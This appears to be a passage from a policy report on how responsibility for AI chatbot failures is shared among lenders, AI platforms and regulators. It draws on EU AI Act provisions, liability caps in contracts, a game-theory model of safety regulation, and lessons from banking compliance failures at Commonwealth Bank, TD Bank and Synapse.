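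The rule gives the regulator one licensed firm to hold to account, however many suppliers that firm uses. If a bank told its supervisor that the platform's filter had missed the problem, it would be admitting a failure in its own oversight. The bank also has a reason to check its suppliers, because it can't pass the blame on to them. But the rule does little to make the platform answerable to anyone except its customer, although the EU separately supervises a few critical suppliers.

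A consumer lender that isn't a bank may fall outside both texts. It is still responsible to its borrowers under consumer and contract law, so the main difference is that no banking supervisor examines how it manages its suppliers.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility more evenly. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Most of the duties of both concern high-risk systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness. A lender's chatbot that only reads out balances probably isn't high-risk, but it would become high-risk if the lender also used it to assess borrowers' credit before offering them new loans.

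*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the provider of a high-risk system to make human oversight possible. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the financial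 rules on internal governance.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

A lender that buys a finished agent from a company such as Salesforce starts out as a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which it can become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
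- It changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third is easy to do by accident. If a manager at the lender added credit assessment to a general-purpose agent's instructions, the lender would take on the provider's duties for that system, including the design of human oversight and the technical documentation.

The original provider must then help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It doesn't have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes how a platform can exclude uses such as credit to avoid the stricter duties. A lender that ignored such an exclusion would have all the provider's duties and no right to the platform's help in meeting them.

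A platform may need more than a disclaimer in its terms of service to protect itself this way. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. Under these, such a disclaimer isn't enough if the provider's other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A platform that banned credit checks in its terms but advertised its agent to lenders for that purpose would probably still be the provider of a high-risk system.

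Platforms that only host models are in a different position. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a general-purpose model becomes part of an AI system only when somebody adds components such as a user interface. On Bedrock the lender adds them, so the lender is probably the provider of its chatbot from the start, and AWS would be a supplier. Article 25 requires a company that supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider what information, technical access and other help it will give. This seems to cover Bedrock's guardrails as well as its models. For example, the agreement could require AWS to disclose a filter's false-positive rate if the lender needs it to meet its own duties.

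### Which dates apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of these duties. It also allowed fines for suppliers that fail to make a written agreement and for original providers that fail to help a new provider.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties, such as making clear to people that they are dealing with an AI |
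| December 2, 2026 | A ban on certain AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, including credit assessment |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices |

The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the transparency duties kept their original date despite the other delays. The lender's chatbot therefore already has to make clear that it is an AI. The rules in Articles 14, 25 and 26 were due to start in August 2026, according to the National Law Review, but they won't apply to credit assessment for another year.

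Some systems may stay exempt for longer. If a system was already on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start, the rules cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that launched a credit-assessment agent in 2027 and kept its design unchanged could stay outside them, although that may be hard if the agent depends on a frequently updated model.

The new ban is an example, for one kind of harm, of a duty aimed at the party with technical control. It applies to systems made to produce such images, and to other systems where that result is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council give filters, guardrails and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. For providers that keep control of a system through a platform, safeguards could also include following up and reporting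 misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such images, so producing one by accident is not a violation.

### Oversight that deployers may not have to carry out

For high-risk systems, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act makes providers design oversight measures that deployers barely have to use. Article 14 lets a provider leave some measures for the deployer to implement. But they read Article 26 as requiring deployers only to assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system passively and suspend it when serious risks appear. The general duty to follow the provider's instructions doesn't clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. They find this odd because deployers are closest to what the system does in practice.

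Suppose the provider of a credit agent recommends that staff review every refusal before the borrower is told. The lender appoints a qualified person, who looks at a weekly chart of refusals but never opens a case. On Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, the lender might have complied.

The text can also be read more strictly. Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system as instructed. It also preserves their freedom to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that the drafters expected deployers to implement those measures. If the provider made the review of refusals a condition of use in its instructions, a lender that skipped the review would have trouble showing that it had followed the instructions. A vague recommendation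 would be much harder to enforce. Until a court or the Commission settles which reading is correct, a lot depends on how precisely providers write their instructions.

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the provider's side of the arrangement works for agents. A stop button helps only if somebody can tell in time that the agent is going wrong, and returning to a safe state may be impossible after an irreversible action. Providers need detailed information about the underlying model to explain a system's failures, but the Act doesn't require model developers to disclose enough of it. A lender that becomes a provider by building on Bedrock would have the same problem, with fewer specialists to deal with it.

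### US state laws

The main US state laws on advanced AI focus on model developers rather than the platforms that deploy their models. California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It puts its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also targets large developers. Both laws mainly address catastrophic harm rather than smaller harms, such as those from a wrong answer about a late fee.

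Under SB 53, a platform that only hosts another company's model has no developer's duties for that model, because it didn't train it. Amazon could have such duties for a large enough model of its own but would have none for Anthropic's, even if it sold both through Bedrock. The lender has no such duties for either model.

Some state laws cover deployers of AI as well as developers. A 2025 Texas law, for example, prohibits both from building or using AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, among other things. A company whose chatbot misleads borrowers by mistake would lack that intent. For ordinary failures of a platform's controls, US borrowers therefore still depend mostly on older laws about consumer protection, discrimination and negligence, under which they usually pursue the lender first.

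### What the contract does with the loss

If the lender has to compensate its borrowers, it can recover little of that money from the platform under a standard cloud contract. AWS's customer agreement has long offered services "as is", meaning AWS doesn't promise that they will work without errors. It has also capped AWS's liability at what the customer paid for the service in the 12 months before the claim arose.

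The cap matters because the harm a model causes can cost much more than running it. Suppose the lender pays AWS $20,000 a year for the chatbot, and the chatbot's wrong advice about skipped payments costs the lender $500,000 in refunds and legal fees. Even if the lender proved that AWS was at fault, it could recover at most $20,000, or 4% of its loss. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small lender normally has to accept the standard terms.

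Contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises by one party to cover the other's losses from particular claims. Cloud customers commonly promise to cover the platform if a third party sues over how they used the service. The big AI companies, in turn, promise to defend business customers against some copyright claims over what a model produces. Microsoft's promise, introduced in 2023, applies only if the customer uses certain content filters and other safeguards. A lender that turned off a required filter could therefore lose its protection, which gives it a stronger reason to keep the filter on than most safety advice does. But these promises concern copyright and similar rights, so they don't cover a borrower who defaulted after following bad advice.

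Such terms are understandable, since AWS doesn't know the lender's repayment policy and charges too little per request to sensibly insure every decision that customers make with its models. They are harder to defend when something the platform controls fails, such as a new version of a filter that misses more than the old one. Gardhouse and colleagues note that US software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, and that this undermines safety when whoever is made responsible lacks practical control.

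### When a duty on one company lowers safety

Putting responsibility on the deployer can also change how much safety work others do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between a developer and a specialist, which adapts the developer's general-purpose model for a particular use. The lender would be a specialist. The game has four steps:

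1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer invests in safety.
4. The specialist sees the result and can raise safety further.

Either company can also walk away, in which case neither earns anything. Let *s* be the level of safety the developer reaches and *t* the final level after the specialist's work. Revenue is *r* for each unit of final safety, and the developer gets a share *d* of it. Costs rise with the square of the effort:

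developer's profit = *d* × *r* × *t* − *c*₀ × *s*²

specialist's profit = (1 − *d*) × *r* × *t* − *c*₁ × (*t* − *s*)²

Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each company. Without regulation, both invest something, because safer products earn more. If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a minimum safety level *F*, the developer can invest less and leave the specialist to make up the difference. The developer needs to contribute only enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing, which is *F* − √((1 − *d*) × *r* × *F* ÷ *c*₁), or nothing if that number is negative.

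Laufer and colleagues prove that the rule lowers safety exactly when *F* is below the level the companies would have reached without regulation and the developer earns more by making this smallest contribution than by investing as before. They also prove that whenever the two companies share the revenue, some minimum levels lower safety.

A small example shows the size of the effect when *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the revenue is split evenly. The second column shows the result without regulation. The third shows the result when only the specialist is required to reach 0.40, and the fourth shows the result when the developer must reach 0.30 and the specialist 0.60.

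| | No rule | Rule for specialist only | Rules for both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Developer's safety level | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Final safety level | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

When only the specialist has a duty, the developer stops investing, final safety falls by a fifth, and the specialist loses most of its profit. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has a similar effect. A lower minimum has no effect, because the developer does better by investing as before.

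When the rule places duties on both the developer and the specialist, safety rises and both companies earn more. An informal promise couldn't have achieved this, because once the developer had invested 0.30, the specialist would have earned slightly more by stopping at 0.55 than by going on to 0.60. The rule requires the specialist to reach 0.60, which makes the developer's extra investment worthwhile.

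Laufer and colleagues prove their result for a simplified market and don't test it on real companies. They assume that revenue rises with safety, the regulator enforces its rules perfectly, and the specialist can always add the missing safety if it pays enough. In practice, a lender can't afford to retrain Anthropic's model. They also don't model a separate platform. A real developer sells to many specialists, some of whom would leave if it cut its safety work. Laufer and colleagues do simulate one developer with three specialists, and in that simulation a rule that applied only to specialists lowered safety for two of the three.

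The model still points to a problem with the banking rule. A bank is fully responsible for what its chatbot does, while a standard contract limits the platform's share of the loss to a year's fees. This is close to a duty on the specialist alone, and it gives the platform little financial reason to improve a filter beyond what customers will pay for. A bank large enough to influence the platform can counter this by demanding specific safety work in the contract. The AI Act is closer to the arrangement with duties on both, since providers, deployers and suppliers all have some. But if Gardhouse and colleagues are right about Article 26, the deployer's duties may be too weak to hold it to the higher level.

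## What happened when banks bought compliance technology?

Banks bought software to help them follow the law long before anyone sold guardrails for chatbots, and regulators held the banks responsible for the results. Their experience is therefore a good guide to what happens when a firm buys oversight. RegTech is technology that firms use to meet regulatory, compliance and reporting requirements. *RegTech*, by Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues, cites an estimate that financial institutions spent more than $30 billion on it in 2020. The technology has helped some firms, but two large banks ran monitoring systems for years with large gaps in coverage that they either didn't notice or didn't fix.

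### From a transaction to a report

Banks use transaction monitoring to check customers' payments for signs of money laundering. Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest, processes more than 16 million transactions a day, too many for its staff to read. The bank and AUSTRAC, the agency that enforces Australia's money-laundering law, agreed on a statement of facts that describes how the bank monitors them. The statement is attached to Commonwealth Bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

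1. Software compares transactions with a set of rules and raises an alert when a pattern looks unusual. Employees who notice something odd can also raise an alert by hand.
2. An analyst investigates the alert and passes anything suspicious to a senior analyst.
3. If the senior analyst also suspects a crime, the bank has three business days to report it to AUSTRAC.
4. Another team considers whether the bank should keep the customer.

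Large cash deposits go through a simpler process. The bank must report every deposit of A$10,000 or more within ten business days, whether or not it looks suspicious. Software produces these reports without anyone needing to judge the deposits.

The lender's chatbot would have a similar process if the platform's filter flagged messages and the lender's staff read them.

### How monitoring becomes box-ticking

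Box-ticking means having the outward signs of a control without checking that the control reduces the harm it is meant to prevent. In transaction monitoring, those signs include a list of rules, a count of closed alerts and filed reports. A bank can have all of these and still miss most of the money laundering.

The rules can be unsuitable for the product. In 2017 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, began to offer Zelle, a service for sending money to other people. According to the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, TD Bank applied rules meant for wire transfers to Zelle from 2020. One of them raised an alert only if an account received at least $10,000 within five business days. Zelle had limits of $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, so a single sender could trigger that rule only by sending the full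 30-day limit within a week. TD Bank still cited these rules to a regulator as examples of its Zelle monitoring, without describing the thresholds. TD Bank admitted the facts in its separate plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.

Investigations can become a formality too. By 2018 TD Bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts, and its staff dealt with fewer than 60% of alerts on time. When a senior executive questioned whether the programme had enough resources, the global head of anti-money laundering responded in part with a plan to "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor". Shorter reviews let staff close more alerts, which improves the figures managers see even if investigators find less crime.

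The cost of investigating alerts also affects which rules banks choose. TD Bank's auditors found in 2018 that its software didn't monitor all the countries the bank considered high-risk. Managers then approved only changes that wouldn't increase the number of false alarms, so staff could remove countries that were no longer high-risk but couldn't add countries that had become high-risk.

Finally, a bank can treat its reports as proof that the system works. In 2016 Commonwealth Bank reviewed its "intelligent" deposit machines, which accepted anonymous cash and made it available for transfer immediately. It rated the remaining risk as low because it was monitoring the machines and reporting suspicious deposits. Those reports showed that the monitoring caught something, but also that criminals were probably using the machines. By then the bank had known for about a year that syndicates had laundered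 several million dollars through them. It didn't begin to limit daily cash deposits until November 2017, and later admitted that earlier limits would have disrupted money laundering by drug syndicates.

### What European supervisors found

In July 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, warned that "unthinking" use of compliance technology (RegTech) was creating risks of its own. The EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025) draws partly on a database where national supervisors report serious weaknesses in financial institutions. In 2023 and 2024 they reported 277 such weaknesses linked to RegTech, at more than half of the institutions in that period's reports.

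The EBA also surveyed supervisors, and 52 authorities from 29 countries replied. The table shows how many had each of four concerns.

| Concern about RegTech | Share of supervisors |
|---|---:|
| Outsourcing poses a significant or very significant risk | 55% |
| So does automation without adequate safeguards | 46% |
| Institutions lack the in-house skills to use it well | 36% |
| Reliance on a few products creates a significant risk | 32% |

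About a third also saw significant risks from institutions that didn't test their systems adequately or couldn't demonstrate that they worked.

The database can't show that RegTech makes compliance worse, because it contains only institutions with serious weaknesses. Suppose 900 of 1,000 institutions monitor transactions with software and 100 do it by hand, and the software halves the risk of a serious weakness from 10% to 5%. Supervisors would report 45 institutions that use software and 10 that don't. If the software played some part in each of the 45 cases, 82% of the institutions in the database would have a weakness linked to RegTech, even though RegTech had halved the risk.

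The EBA has also overstated the figure. Its press release *A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering* (2025) attributed over half of serious compliance failures to improper use of RegTech, but the report it accompanied counts institutions. A bank with five weaknesses would be included even if only one involved RegTech, so the share of failures could be well below half.

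The survey is limited in a different way, because it records what supervisors think rather than how often things go wrong. But supervisors inspect these firms, so their answers are informative about the kinds of problems they find. Apart from reliance on a few products, which affects many firms at once, the concerns in the table are mostly about how the buyer manages the technology. The EBA describes similar problems at financial technology firms. A review of a small number of them found that they often had too few staff to handle the alerts their tools produced, and that some staff didn't know enough to analyse the alerts.

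The EBA says RegTech can streamline work and help institutions manage large amounts of data, and it doesn't advise firms to avoid the technology. Twenty-nine percent of supervisors reported good practice. But researchers need to compare how firms do with and without the technology to find out whether it helps.

### A comparison of US broker-dealers

Charoenwong and colleagues could make such a comparison because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed its rules in 2014. Broker-dealers trade securities for customers and for themselves. After several large frauds, the SEC required broker-dealers that hold customers' assets to report on their internal controls over those assets. These firms make up about 5% of the industry. The others offer similar services but pass customers' assets to another firm, so the requirement didn't cover them and they could serve as a comparison group.

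The researchers followed both groups over the eight years around the change. The firms under the new rule bought more servers and were more likely to install software that combines a company's records. Their IT budgets rose by 24% and their profits fell by 14%. The likelihood of a customer complaint or employee misconduct also fell by four percentage points.

This last result is surprising because most of the complaints concerned matters unrelated to the rule, such as unsuitable investment advice and excessive trading. Charoenwong and colleagues think that firms first improved their records to comply and then found other uses for them. With better data, a firm could add software to manage its communications with customers, which made it easier to monitor its employees. The researchers found further support for this explanation in the pandemic, when broker-dealers that already had better technology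 avoided complaints more successfully.

The study is better evidence about the effects of RegTech than the EBA's database, but the SEC didn't choose the firms at random. Firms that hold customers' assets tend to be larger, and although the researchers adjusted for size and type of business, some differences may remain. Collier also notes in *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too* that they didn't examine the rule's central purpose, to protect customers. A fall in complaints about bad advice doesn't show that customers' assets were safer.

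Small firms benefited least. The smallest avoided damages worth less than a tenth of the increase in their IT budgets. Acquisitions increased, and larger firms gained market share. AI platforms may avoid part of this problem because a small lender can pay for a filter per request instead of installing its own servers.

These broker-dealers also used their new technology to watch their own staff and customers more closely. They bought tools rather than handing the work to a supplier, so the study is weaker evidence for delegating it.

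### What software leaves out of the law

A bank that buys compliance software also buys someone else's interpretation of the law. The law professor Kenneth Bamberger examined this problem after the 2008 financial crisis in *Technologies of Compliance*. According to Caroline Bradley's review in the online law journal Jotwell, Bamberger argues that programmers interpret the law when they turn it into code, often turning a broad principle into a fixed rule. The regulator may have chosen a principle because a fixed rule would miss too much.

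When a bank uses software to flag suspicious transactions, it can lose some of the judgment that US law calls for. Banks must report certain transactions of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect them, and one ground for suspicion is that the customer wouldn't normally be expected to make such a transaction. A programmer has to replace "normally" with something a computer can calculate, such as a total over five days.

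One TD Bank customer claimed to be a heating and air-conditioning company with annual sales of no more than $500,000. Over nine months, suspicious activity in its accounts included more than $3.5 million in payments and other transactions, hundreds of plane ticket purchases, and cash withdrawals in several countries. FinCEN considered these clear warning signs of human trafficking. The bank had the sales figure on file but reported the activity late, after law enforcement contacted it.

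Bamberger was also concerned about who makes these choices and who can see them. A vendor's programmers write its code in private, without the public debate that lawmakers give a law, and neither the regulator nor the bank's own managers may fully understand the result. People also tend to trust an automated answer, especially when it suits them, and a precise-looking score can hide how uncertain the underlying estimate is. Bamberger believed these problems played a critical part in the crisis. The article's remedies include more transparency, regulators with better technical skills, and a continuing role for human judgement.

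*Understanding RegTech for Digital Regulatory Compliance* (Butler and O'Brien, 2018) describes an experiment intended to make the translation easier to check. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, ran it over two weeks in November 2017 with more than 50 people from banks, law firms, software companies and universities.

The participants first rewrote a set of reporting rules in a structured form of English that both people and computers could read. Software engineers then linked the terms in those rules to the matching fields in anonymised customer data from Santander. A program used the rules to find the right data, do the calculations and fill in a balance sheet form for the Bank of England. When the participants changed a rule, the program used the new version to fill in the form, and nobody had to rewrite the program.

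This improves on a system whose rules exist only in code, because a lawyer could read the intermediate version and object to it. But the experiment covered a reporting duty with a standard form, which is much easier to put into software than a duty to notice suspicious behaviour. It was also a proof of concept that used one bank's data. The Cork researchers appear to have had a stake in its success, because they acknowledge public funding to commercialise the software that held the rules.

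Butler and O'Brien also report that vendors often refuse to disclose how their products work, citing intellectual property, and that lawyers they spoke to criticised banks for accepting vendors' claims without question. Similarly, a lender that uses an AI platform can read the rules it writes for tool use, but usually can't see the training data or labelling instructions that determine what a content filter treats as harmful.

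### Commonwealth Bank's missing code

Commonwealth Bank's reporting software identified cash deposits at its new machines by two transaction codes. In November 2012 the bank introduced a third code to remove an error message in its online banking service, but nobody updated the reporting software to look for it. Over almost three years, the bank failed to report 53,506 large cash deposits on time, which AUSTRAC valued at about A$625 million in total.

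The bank discovered the problem in August 2015, when AUSTRAC asked about two deposits mentioned in the bank's report about a suspicious customer. AUSTRAC couldn't find the separate cash reports that should have accompanied them. In a public statement, Commonwealth Bank (2017) blamed a coding error that followed an unrelated software update. The error doesn't explain why the problem lasted, because a monthly comparison of the number of large deposits with the number of reports would have revealed it.

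The bank had a second gap over almost the same period. When it merged data from two systems in October 2012, the field marking accounts as personal or commercial was left blank for 778,370 accounts. The monitoring rules depended on that field, so they didn't work as intended on those accounts. The bank found the error itself in June 2014 but took until October 2015 to restore full monitoring.

People made mistakes too. The bank filed 149 reports of suspicious activity late or not at all, mostly because staff misunderstood the law. Some believed they didn't have to report a customer again if they had reported similar behaviour in the previous three months. So replacing software with people would not have solved the bank's problems. Software errors can be easier to correct because they are consistent. Once the bank knew which code was missing, it found and reported every affected deposit within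 about six weeks.

In 2018 Commonwealth Bank agreed to pay a penalty of A$700 million in a case that involved two gaps in its compliance controls. No supplier is blamed for either gap in the agreed facts. Both gaps arose when the bank changed its own systems. A deployer runs a similar risk if it changes its chatbot without checking whether the platform's controls still cover it.

### TD Bank's unmonitored trillions

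TD Bank knew about some of the gaps in its transaction monitoring but did not fix them. When it set up its monitoring system in 2008, it used ready-made rules from its vendor without considering whether they suited its products and risks. It also failed to give many types of transaction the codes that the software needed to monitor them. As a result, the system missed 98% of domestic electronic transfers between banks, which include wages and bill payments. Employees proposed a rule for these transfers in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it.

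According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Most of those transactions were presumably legitimate. But three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, one of them with the help of five employees. TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties to settle the criminal case.

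Cost was a major reason for these failures. Senior executives wanted to keep spending flat, and the heads of the compliance programme listed doing so as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. In 2021 managers described developing new monitoring rules as "regrettable spend" unless it was absolutely required.

Changing software made compliance worse for a time. TD Bank froze its rules from late 2016 to 2019 during an upgrade that took two years longer than planned. It then decided to replace the system, and for another four years it added no new rules to the old one. The new system did not start operating until August 2024. A deployer considering a move to another AI platform would probably face a similar temptation to leave known faults in the old controls until the move is complete.

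One benefit of the replacement was that staff could compare the two systems in 2023 and see how much the old one missed. One presentation to executives included an estimate that the new system would cover an extra $220 billion of transactions a month. The bank started to reduce the risk only after a regulator learned of the gaps. FinCEN found that annual reviews had wrongly listed domestic transfers as covered for years because nobody had tested whether they were.

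### Synapse and the missing ledger

Synapse was a software company that connected financial apps with banks. The apps dealt with customers, the banks held the money, and Synapse passed instructions between them. It also kept track of how much each customer had at each bank. Its product was broader than RegTech, but the banks relied on it for records they needed to do their own jobs.

The *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, describes how the arrangement failed. By September 2023, both Synapse and one of its partner banks, Evolve, knew that Evolve was holding tens of millions of dollars less than it should have been. The two companies have publicly blamed each other. In 2023 Synapse also began spreading customers' money across several other banks, which made the records harder to reconcile.

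Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. On May 11, Evolve lost access to the online dashboard where it could look up customers' balances and stopped receiving Synapse's daily ledger reports. Evolve froze the accounts that day. Another partner, Lineage Bank, also froze transactions and later hired a former Synapse employee to help work out who owned what.

Thousands of people lost access to their money, some for more than eight months. Some couldn't pay for rent, food or medical care. A court-appointed trustee estimated that the banks held between $60 million and $90 million less than Synapse's records showed. Better records at the banks might not have prevented the shortfall, but they would have helped the banks tell customers much sooner how much each was owed.

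Synapse itself could do little to compensate anyone, and the right to hold a supplier accountable is of little use if the supplier has no money left. A September 2025 judgment, described in CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*, imposed a $1 penalty on Synapse, which allowed the agency to pay victims from a fund it keeps for that purpose. EMARKETER's *Synapse meltdown comes closer to resolution with CFPB payout* reports that the payment will be $46 million, which is unlikely to cover every loss.

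### What carries over to AI platforms

The most practical lesson for a deployer is to check coverage separately from accuracy, because even the best filter can't catch anything in messages that never reach it. Each day the lender could count the conversations on its website, the entries in its logs and the messages that the guardrail checked, and investigate any difference. On Bedrock, this comparison could reveal that a programmer had used an entry point that the logs don't cover. The comparison needs no special knowledge of AI and is close to how AUSTRAC discovered the missing reports.

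The lender is also likely to face the same pressure to reduce alerts that banks did. If its staff can't keep up with flagged messages, the cheapest solution is to loosen the filter. That may be the right decision if most of the flags are wrong, but the lender should first read a sample of the messages that the new setting would let through, to check for problems the filter would miss.

The lender should also keep its own copy of any record it would need if the platform shut down. An AI platform's failure would usually do less immediate damage than Synapse's did, because the lender could answer borrowers by phone while it found another supplier. But if a borrower's repayment plan were recorded only in a conversation stored by the platform, the lender might be unable to prove what it had promised.

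Software lets a company recheck old records after it finds a fault, and this advantage could be greater for AI than for banking. Commonwealth Bank was able to search its old transactions for the missing code. A lender that discovers a fault in its filter can run a corrected version over its stored conversations and contact the borrowers who received bad advice, but only if it turned on logging and kept the logs.

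The biggest difference is that banks have long-established reporting duties and supervisors with legal powers over them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines large US banks, brought its own action against TD Bank in its *Consent Order* (2024). PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Lineage Bank agreed to a consent order with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank regulator. AI platforms have no equivalent supervisor that regularly examines their filters and can order them to fix faults.

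Supervision gives an outsider the chance to find a problem, but it doesn't guarantee good monitoring. TD Bank's gaps lasted more than a decade despite regular examinations. AUSTRAC, however, could tell that two cash reports were missing because the law defined exactly which deposits Commonwealth Bank had to report, and when. No law requires the lender to report every conversation in which its chatbot gives a borrower the wrong late fee, and no authority collects such reports. If the mistake went on for three years, as Commonwealth Bank's did, a borrower who checked the bill would probably be the first person outside the lender to notice.

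## Does a platform have reason to be strict with its own customers?

No supervisor regularly examines the filters that AI platforms sell, so how strict a platform is depends largely on its own motives. Strictness can cost it money, because suspending a customer ends that customer's payments, and tightening the filters annoys customers whose harmless messages it blocks. Auditors and other paid overseers have long had the same problem, and their behavior is some guide to how platforms will act.

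### What a gatekeeper has to lose

Legal scholars call a private party a gatekeeper if it can stop a client's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate. The usual example is an auditor, because a company that can't get its accounts signed will struggle to raise money. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) traces the theory to work by the law professors Reinier Kraakman and John Coffee. A gatekeeper usually gains less from misconduct than its client does, since it gets only a fee. But it may have more to lose, because its other clients pay for its good reputation, which one scandal can destroy.

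The argument can be written as an inequality. A gatekeeper has a financial reason to be strict when:

*p* × (*L* + *R*) > *M*

Here *p* is the chance that someone discovers a failure and traces it to the gatekeeper. *L* is what the gatekeeper would then owe in damages and fines, *R* is the business it would lose through a damaged reputation, and *M* is the profit it would lose if strictness drove the customer away. Suppose a platform makes $2 million in profit from a customer and *p* is 5%. The platform has reason to be strict only if *L* + *R* is more than $40 million. If *p* were 25%, $8 million would be enough, so better detection can strengthen the incentive as much as heavier penalties can.

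A US appeals court relied on this reasoning in 1990, in DiLeo v. Ernst & Young. Judge Frank Easterbrook thought it irrational for a large accounting firm to help a client commit fraud, because two years of audit fees were far less than the firm would lose if people believed it covered up for clients. A decade later, Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts, which turned out to be fraudulent. The scandal destroyed Andersen, which had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its worldwide revenue.

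Easterbrook was right about how much such a firm could lose, but individuals within the firm make the decision. The partner in charge of a large account may depend on it for most of their income and standing, even if the firm could easily do without it. A platform's sales manager whose bonus depends on one big customer could be in the same position.

Langenbucher describes other conditions in which reputation fails to restrain a gatekeeper. Outsiders may be unable to recognise a failure even after it happens. Reputation may also be worth less during a market boom, when buyers are in a hurry, or to a firm that doesn't expect to last long. All of these could apply to young companies selling AI compliance products.

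### How large the terms are for a platform

For an ordinary mistake, *p* is probably tiny. If the lender's chatbot quotes the wrong late fee, a borrower has to notice, and then somebody has to connect the error with the platform, even though it looks like the lender's mistake and usually is. *p* is much higher for a scam that makes the news or an attack that the police investigate. A platform can also influence *p* somewhat, because it holds much of the evidence. If it never measures how much its filter misses, a court or journalist can't find figures that would embarrass it.

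*L* is small when the standard contract determines the platform's liability. If the contract caps that liability at one year's fees, and the platform's margin is 30% of those fees, expected liability alone exceeds the margin only when *p* is above 30%. The cap does not limit fines or claims by people who never signed the contract, so *L* could become much larger if courts extended the theory in the Workday case to platforms.

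*R* could be enormous. A platform with profits of $10 billion a year would lose $40 million if those profits fell by 0.4% for one year. But for that to happen, customers have to hear about the failure, care about it and be able to leave. Auditors have a reputation to protect because investors read their reports, but borrowers who use the lender's chatbot may not know that Amazon has anything to do with it. A reputation for leniency would also attract some deployers to a platform.

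*M* varies most. If the lender pays AWS $20,000 a year and the margin is 30%, AWS risks only $6,000 by being strict. With *p* at 5%, that risk is worth taking if $120,000 is at stake. A government or a large bank might bring in thousands of times as much as the lender. The theory therefore predicts that platforms will find it easier to suspend small customers than large ones.

The platform could afford to lose any one lender of this size, but a stricter default setting that drove away 1,000 of them would cost it $6 million a year.

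A platform's refusal also carries less weight than an auditor's. Langenbucher notes that gatekeeping works best when the law requires clients to get the gatekeeper's approval. No such law requires deployers to use a platform, and a rejected customer can often go to a competitor or run an open model itself.

### Overseers paid by the companies they oversee

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Since the 1970s the main agencies have charged the issuers of those debts rather than the investors who use the ratings. Before the 2008 crisis, a bank assembling mortgage securities could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models and optimism about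 house prices contributed too, so the fees can't explain every bad rating.

The agencies kept their place in the market. Kruck explains that regulators had for decades used ratings to set requirements for financial firms, which gave issuers a reason to buy ratings whether or not they were accurate. After the crisis, US regulators tried to remove ratings from their rules, but this had little effect on the agencies' power because investors had built ratings into their own practices. Kruck adds that closer supervision may even have strengthened the agencies by confirming them as a legitimate part of the system.

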